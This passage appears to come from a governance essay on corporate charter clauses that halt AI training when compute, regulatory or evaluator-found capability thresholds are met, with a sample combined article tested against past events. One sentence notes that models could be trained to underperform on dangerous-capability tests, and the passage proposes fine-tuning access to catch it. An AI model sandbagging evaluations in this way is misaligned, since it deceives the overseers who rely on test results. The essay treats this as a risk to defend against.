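Models with similar overall scores can also differ in ways that matter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index with roughly equal scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less when Epoch graded their work by hand. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

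### An evaluator's overall judgement

An evaluator can judge a model whose abilities exceed what its tests can measure, because it can use new evidence. In June 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It still reached a judgement by drawing on earlier trends, the model's mistakes on an open-ended research task and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR believed the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks.

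Whether this conclusion would require a halt depends on the trigger's default. The sample evaluator clause requires a halt only if the evaluator finds that a model has the Capability, so training could have continued. If the clause required a halt unless the evaluator could rule the Capability out, "likely unable" might not have been enough to avoid one. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

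Changes in an evaluator's judgement are harder to see than changes in its scale. METR's January revision had a version number and a table of old and new scores. If METR's staff gradually expected more before saying that a model could automate research, there would be no such record. METR's November update already relies on staff opinion for some tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR employees considered none of those evaluations useful. Describing the ability in the charter would limit this drift, though the evaluator would still decide how much evidence is enough.

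### Access and publication

Whichever test or scale a clause borrows, the evaluator needs access to the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff had received access similar to employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

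These terms suit public reporting better than a halt trigger. If the trigger takes effect only when the evaluator publishes, a delay of a few weeks could let a training run finish. The charter could instead start the halt when the evaluator delivers its finding to the board, with publication to follow. It should also state that no redaction can remove the finding itself.

Even narrow redactions can make a finding difficult to check. In early November METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, which Newsroom America describes as heavily redacted. METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noted that METR could share almost none of the relevant data, and redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version fitted the data quite well with a single jump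 in capability followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A trigger set at a doubling of the pace might apply on METR's reading but not on this one, and stockholders could not check which was right.

If access ends or the evaluator closes, the sample clause stops working without anybody amending it, because an evaluator that cannot test a model cannot make a finding about it. A developer that expected an unwelcome result could avoid it by letting the access agreement lapse. The charter could reverse the default by allowing training above a certain size only with a recent finding that the model lacks the Capability. That would give the company a strong reason to keep an evaluator at work, but it would also let the evaluator halt the company's training by being slow.

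Outside evaluations may be too slow to trigger a halt in time. METR says a time horizon measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it does not promise to test every notable model. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a result. It also publishes results only once a model is public, long after a training halt would have been useful. A developer would have to contract for earlier and more regular testing.

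### Whether to trust an evaluator with the condition

Evaluators still have advantages over the other outsiders a charter could rely on. Their staff work on measurement full time and notice when a test fails. Between January and May 2026, METR changed its task set, corrected its formula and warned of its scale's upper limit. By contrast, California's first recommendations on its definition of a frontier model are not due until January 2027. An evaluator also does not sell the model it tests, so it loses no revenue from a halt.

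METR depends on AI developers for access to their models and for the tokens needed to use them. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says they have provided both. An evaluator that halted a company's largest training run might find its next agreement harder to negotiate. No published METR result has halted such a run so far, so METR established its record of candour when developers had much less to lose.

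METR also has no public procedure for changing its standard, unlike the federal agencies that review new editions of toy and workplace standards. METR publishes its data and code and explains its changes well, but it decides on them alone. It acknowledged that it had updated its tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria" and that the new set measured a slightly different quantity. That is acceptable in research, where readers can compare both versions. Under a dynamic evaluator clause, stockholders would learn from METR's update log that their halt condition had changed, after the new scale was in use.

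## Clauses that combine fixed and updating parts, tested against past events

A drafter can use any of six devices to combine static and dynamic references. In the sample wording for each, an opening "…" stands for "The Corporation shall not begin or continue to train any AI model that".

### The stricter of two standards

> "… uses more operations in training than the lower of 10^26 and the figure that the Regulator sets from time to time."

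Under this stricter-of rule, the Regulator can lower the limit but cannot raise it above 10^26. If the Regulator sets its figure at 10^25, the limit is 10^25. If it later raises its figure to 10^27, the limit returns to 10^26.

Numerical standards are easy to compare, but others, such as the old and new versions of Anthropic's weapons threshold, may have no obvious order. The drafter can avoid ranking them by requiring a halt when a model meets either one.

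The rule lets outsiders add halts but not remove them. If the Regulator lowered its figure to get reports from more companies, it would also stop this corporation's training, perhaps without knowing it. The rule also misses capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations unless the Regulator lowers its figure.

### A fixed limit with scheduled review

> "… uses more than 10^26 operations in training. The board shall publish an independent review of this figure each year. On each anniversary of the Adoption Date, this figure falls to one third of its previous level, unless the stockholders have read that year's review and voted to keep the figure."

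Setting a date for the review makes it more likely to happen. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey finding that US federal agencies reviewed their rules more often when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". One version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, an AI bill that was vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

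A charter cannot order the board to adopt whatever the review recommends, because under section 242 the board must itself declare an amendment advisable. A board that preferred the old figure could publish the review and do nothing. Under the sample wording, the figure therefore falls automatically unless there is a vote to keep it. Cutting it to one third each year roughly matches the 2024 estimate of efficiency gains, and would bring the limit to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. Delaware law probably lets the charter depend on that vote, since the vote is an action by a body.

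Whoever controls a majority of the votes can keep the old figure every year, however badly it fits. At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share would be enough to do this. The drafter could exclude from this vote any shares that management controls.

### An equivalence test

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024, reproduced in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, had two alternative tests. The first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The second covered any model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks of general performance, compared with a model trained with 10^26 operations "in 2024".

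The position of the date matters. An earlier draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) put "in 2024" in both tests, and in the first it might have limited the bill to models trained that year. The version amended on 8 April removed the words from the first test and kept them in the second.

The second test would have been difficult to apply because there was no actual model to compare with. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a court would have had to estimate how well a model using twice as many would have performed and decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". The 2024 benchmarks would soon have been too easy, and nobody could have run later ones on a model that did not exist.

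Another approach is to convert a model's compute into "effective compute", meaning the number of operations it would have needed with the methods of a fixed year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate this. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations two years after the Adoption Date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the model's effective compute is 3.6 × 10^26, and a 10^26 limit requires a halt. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, effective compute is 7.8 × 10^25, and training can continue.

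A charter can avoid both problems by naming a model that exists:

> "… is at least as capable as the Reference Model, when an independent expert tests both under the conditions in Schedule A. The Corporation must show that a model is less capable before it continues training."

If a stockholder sued five years later, the court could ask an expert to test both models with the same tasks, tools, number of attempts and computing power, and to report the difference between their scores with its margin of error. The old tests might no longer distinguish the models, but the expert could run both on new ones. If the Reference Model no longer ran, the expert might still compare the two on a common scale using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can score a model from any subset of benchmarks (hugobowne, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*).

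The charter also has to define "at least as capable". Suppose the Reference Model is OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI scored at 147.06. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.63, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.62 to 147.29. If the corporation must show that the upper end of a model's interval is below the reference score, training stops for a model with Gemini's result, because its upper end is 0.23 points above o3's score. If only the central scores count, training continues. The gap between the two central scores equals about two months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

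The comparison will be possible only if somebody has kept the right material:

- the Reference Model's weights (the numbers that training produced), with the software and settings needed to run it
- the test questions, including unpublished ones, and the scoring code
- the Reference Model's full answers, so that a later expert can score them again
- the count of training operations, with the bills for chip time as a check.

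The final text of SB 1047 contained a similar duty. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and keep the records while the model was available and for five more years. A charter should require an independent custodian to keep the records for as long as the clause lasts, since a company may withdraw the Reference Model long before a dispute. Choosing a model with public weights would reduce the risk of losing it, because many people would have copies.

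*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that developers could train models to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. The expert therefore needs enough access to fine-tune the new model and see whether its scores rise.

The equivalence test covers efficient models, but over time it also covers ordinary ones. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics feared SB 1047 would eventually cover smaller models with similar general capability. In June 2024 the California Legislature replaced that test with the $100 million cost condition. The state's later law, SB 53, also excludes models below its compute threshold, after changes listed in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* analysis.

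This objection is stronger against a halt trigger than against SB 1047, because a company could eventually find that every useful model it trained matched the reference. Setting the reference well above today's best model would delay the problem, but would again leave no actual model to test. An equivalence test based on an existing model therefore works better as a reason to examine a new model than as a reason to stop it permanently.

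### Approval by an independent holder

> "… uses more operations in training than the Compute Limit. The Compute Limit is 10^26, or another figure that the Regulator sets and the Class S holder approves."

The Class S holder here is an independent trust that owns a single special share with no right to dividends. It could accept a figure based on new evidence and reject an increase made for commercial reasons or a low figure meant only for reporting. OpenAI's nonprofit parent already has a similar approval right, so the structure is familiar. SB 1047 also provided for a second approval at one stage, for the regulations in which the state agency would have updated its definition.

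The drafter has to decide what happens if the holder does nothing. For an increase in the limit, treating silence as refusal is the safer default, although the old limit may become outdated. If silence counts as approval, as it does when the American toy regulator fails to object to a new standard, an inattentive trust could let a much looser limit take effect. It also matters who appoints the trustees, because a board that could replace them would in effect control the limit.

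### An ordered list of fallbacks

> "The Compute Limit is the figure that the Regulator has in force. If it has none, the limit is the last figure it set, for up to one year. After that, the limit is 10^26."

SB 1047's final text had one such fallback, which would have kept the old definition "operative until the regulation is adopted". This covered the case where the agency never adopted a figure, but did not clearly cover the case where it adopted one and later withdrew it. The initial figure in Executive Order 14110 was part of the order, so it lost effect when the order was revoked. A charter should therefore contain its own final fallback and apply it whenever the outside figure is missing for any reason.

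Many LIBOR fallbacks were poorly suited to the benchmark ending permanently. A halt trigger could fail less obviously, because an evaluator may keep publishing scores from a saturated test. The charter needs to list the events that count as a failure of the reference, such as a repeal, a change of unit, an evaluator's refusal to test, or its warning that results are unreliable, though the list will probably still miss some.

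### A dated copy in the charter

> "… has an ability described in Schedule B. The Corporation copied Schedule B from version 3.0 of the Framework. Later versions have no effect."

For ordinary contracts, Mitchell's *Progressive Standardization* recommends citing a numbered version of any standard terms and filing a copy with the signed agreement. If the parties lose their copy, they can look for one in a web archive. This works as long as the publisher never alters a numbered version. A charter must include the text itself, because the N-able decision requires operative provisions to appear in the charter.

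Copying an outside standard into a charter also preserves its mistakes. A charter that copied Anthropic's AI research threshold in February 2026 would have kept the threshold's double meaning until the stockholders voted to remove it. Before copying a passage, the drafter should settle any unclear wording and include the definitions the passage relies on.

### A complete combined clause

The following article uses all six devices. Its schedules would contain the details that depend on the company.

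> **Article X: Limits on AI training**
>
> **1. Halt.** The Corporation shall not train an AI model, or let an entity it controls train one:
>
> (a) beyond the Compute Limit;
>
> (b) beyond 10^24 operations, unless the Reviewer has found that the model will remain less capable than the Reference Model; or
>
> (c) after the Reviewer reports to the board that the model has an ability described in Schedule B.
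>
> **2. Compute Limit.** The Compute Limit is 10^26 operations, or any lower figure that the Regulator sets and the Class S holder approves. If the Regulator withdraws an approved figure or changes its unit, that figure applies for one more year, after which the limit is 10^26 operations. The count includes all operations used to train the model, its earlier versions and any model from which it was distilled, and to generate its synthetic data.
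>
> **3. Release.** A halt under 1(a) or 1(b) ends when the Reviewer reports that the model has none of the abilities in Schedule B, by the standard of evidence in that schedule. The report must state how many further operations it permits. It expires after six months. A halt under 1(c) ends only if the Reviewer withdraws its finding.
>
> **4. Reviewer.** The Reviewer is the first organisation listed in Schedule C that accepts the work, has full access to the model and has no financial interest in the Corporation. If no listed organisation meets these conditions, the Class S holder shall name one. If a test can no longer distinguish models at the relevant level, the Reviewer shall use another test of the same ability.
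>
> **5. Schedules.** Schedule A identifies the Reference Model and the conditions for testing it. Schedule B sets out each ability in full. If the Corporation copied a schedule from another document, later changes to that document do not affect the schedule.
>
> **6. Review and records.** Each year the board shall publish the Reviewer's opinion on whether this Article remains suitable. No new release takes effect while that opinion is overdue. An independent custodian shall keep the records listed in Schedule A while this Article is in force.
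>
> **7. Disputes.** If the Class S holder sues to enforce this Article, the Corporation shall stop training the model in question until the court rules or orders otherwise.
>
> **8. Amendment.** Any amendment, repeal or waiver of this Article, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise, requires two thirds of all outstanding votes and the consent of the Class S holder.

The article's rules are written in the charter, and only specific decisions come from outside, such as a figure, an approval or a finding about one model. This should satisfy section 102(d), though no court has considered a clause like it.

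Paragraph 1 also covers entities that the corporation controls. The four sample clauses bind only "the Corporation", so a company might avoid them by training its models in a subsidiary. The investors in N-able anticipated a similar problem, and their agreement restricted actions by "the Company or any of its Subsidiaries".

The floor of 10^24 operations in paragraph 1(b) exempts small experiments from review, but it will become outdated like any other fixed figure. If the Reference Model took 10^26 operations and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match it with 10^24 operations after about two and a half years. The annual opinion should include a warning to stockholders before then.

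### Five past events

The table applies the clauses to five real events. The test is hypothetical, because no company is known to have adopted any of the clauses. Each row assumes that the charter was already in force, that a court would enforce every clause as written, and that the company was training the model described. The assumption about enforcement favors the framework clauses most, because the static version is legally doubtful and the dynamic version is probably invalid.

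In the last event, the government raised its threshold for computer exports from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Because that threshold covered exports rather than training, the table applies the same proportional increase to a training limit, which would rise from 10^26 to about 2.2 × 10^26.

| Event | Model in training | Plain static version | Plain dynamic version | Combined clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
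| **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Uses 2 × 10^26 operations | Statute clause: halts | Statute clause: falls into dispute, because no definition is in force | Halts at 10^26 until release |
| **February 2026:** Anthropic's rewritten policy drops its lower AI research threshold | Can do all entry-level AI research | Framework clause: halts | Framework clause: continues | Halts once the Reviewer reports the ability, which Schedule B describes |
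| **2026:** Anthropic trains frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations | Uses 8 × 10^25 operations and outperforms the Reference Model | Compute clause: continues | Compute clause: continues, because the Regulator's figure is still 10^26 | Halts until release |
| **May 2026:** METR's tasks can no longer measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably | May exceed the charter's 24-hour limit | Evaluator clause: continues, because the evaluator cannot make a finding | Evaluator clause: continues, at least until METR adds longer tasks | Halts until the Reviewer can rule out the ability by other means |
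| **January 2002:** The US government raises its supercomputer threshold after industry pressure | Uses 2 × 10^26 operations | Compute clause: halts | Compute clause: continues | Halts at 10^26 until release |

The static clauses still work when somebody removes or loosens the outside standard, but they fail when models change in ways their drafters did not expect. The dynamic clauses do not clearly require a halt in any row. They might have done better with other sources. For example, a compute clause that followed the EU's figure would have stopped the 8 × 10^25 model at 10^25.

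The combined clause halts training in all five events, but this is weaker evidence for the clause than it seems, because it was drafted with those events in view. All five could have let a dangerous model through, so none of them tests whether the clause would wrongly stop a harmless one. A charter that banned all AI training would have had the same results. The clause can also miss dangerous models. For example, a specialised biology model might need far fewer than 10^24 operations, and paragraph 1(c) would not stop it unless somebody had asked the Reviewer to examine it.

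### Releasing harmless models

The combined clause needs a way to lift the halt, because many large models may not pose the expected risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts this even though it defends compute thresholds.

The release also has to be lawful. If the charter let the board waive the halt at will, a court might see this as a way to suspend the article without the vote that section 242 requires. Even if the court allowed the waiver, the directors would regain the discretion that the clause was meant to remove. Paragraph 3 therefore sets the standard in the charter, and the Reviewer decides only whether a particular model meets it.

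The June 2024 version of SB 1047 included its own release, the "limited duty exemption". A developer could exempt a model before training it if the model's general capability would be no greater than that of another exempt model, or of a model the bill did not cover that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury. If it made an honest mistake, it could avoid a violation by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it complied with the bill's other duties. Amendments described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* analysis later removed the exemption.

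Comparing a new model with one that has already passed review could speed up releases under a charter too. But a model that is weaker overall may still be better at biology or hacking, so the Reviewer would have to check each ability in Schedule B. A developer would also have more reason to judge its own model generously when facing a halt than when facing SB 1047's safety duties, so the combined clause does not let the corporation exempt itself.

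*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that proving a model lacks a capability is far harder than showing that it has one. If Schedule B did not specify how much evidence was enough, a cautious Reviewer might never release anything. The Reviewer also cannot test a model before it exists, so releases would have to come in stages. For example, the Reviewer could test a model at 10^26 operations and then permit another 10^26, which would take 116 days on the 25,000-chip system described earlier. During each pause for testing, the company would have to leave expensive chips idle or use them for other work.

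### Litigation and delay

A longer clause gives the parties more to argue about. Under the static compute clause, they would mainly argue about how to count operations. Under the combined clause, they could also dispute whether the Reviewer was independent, whether the test conditions were fair, and whether a release covered a later version of the model.

Some of these disputes could outlast the training run. The N-able case took 16 months from complaint to decision, although the two sides agreed on the facts. Delaware's Court of Chancery can move much faster when a deadline is close. It decided a 2024 case about the advertising company The Trade Desk in about a month, but the outcome depended on a single question of law. A dispute over two models' capabilities would need expert evidence and probably more time.

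Paragraph 7 stops training during a lawsuit so that the company cannot finish the model before the court rules. It applies only to suits by the Class S holder, because otherwise anyone with one share could halt the company's work by filing a complaint. Other stockholders could still ask the court for an order to stop training.

A drafter who finds this too complicated could leave out the equivalence test and keep the 10^26 limit, the release and the amendment rule. The shorter clause would give the same result in the first and last rows of the table but would miss the efficient model in the third row.

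### The votes needed to remove the clause

Fixed text in a charter lasts only until enough stockholders vote to change it, and a two-thirds requirement may protect it less than it appears to. The Trade Desk's charter required two thirds of the votes to amend certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation with a new charter that would conflict with some of those articles. The chief executive held about 49% of the votes, so the proposal was almost certain to get a simple majority.

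In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024), Vice Chancellor Fioravanti held that a simple majority was enough. The company was using the section of Delaware's corporate statute on conversions, while the two-thirds rule applied to charter amendments. Delaware treats each section of the statute as independent, so a company may use one procedure to get a result that would have been harder to reach under another.

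Careful wording can close this gap. In a 1998 case that Fioravanti discusses, the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a requirement for a special vote on changes to a charter "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". An earlier charter had said only "by amendment … or otherwise", and the courts had refused to apply its voting requirement to a merger. Paragraph 8 uses the longer phrase and adds conversions. Without such wording, once the board had proposed a move to another state, the holder of Anthropic's Class F share could probably approve it alone, even if the charter required two thirds of the votes to amend the halt trigger.

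However well the clause is worded, stockholders can remove it if they have the required votes and, under paragraph 8, the Class S holder's consent. The trust's independence could therefore matter more than the size of the majority. But if the trust could never agree to a change, the company would be left with a 10^26 limit and a list of abilities that might one day make no sense.
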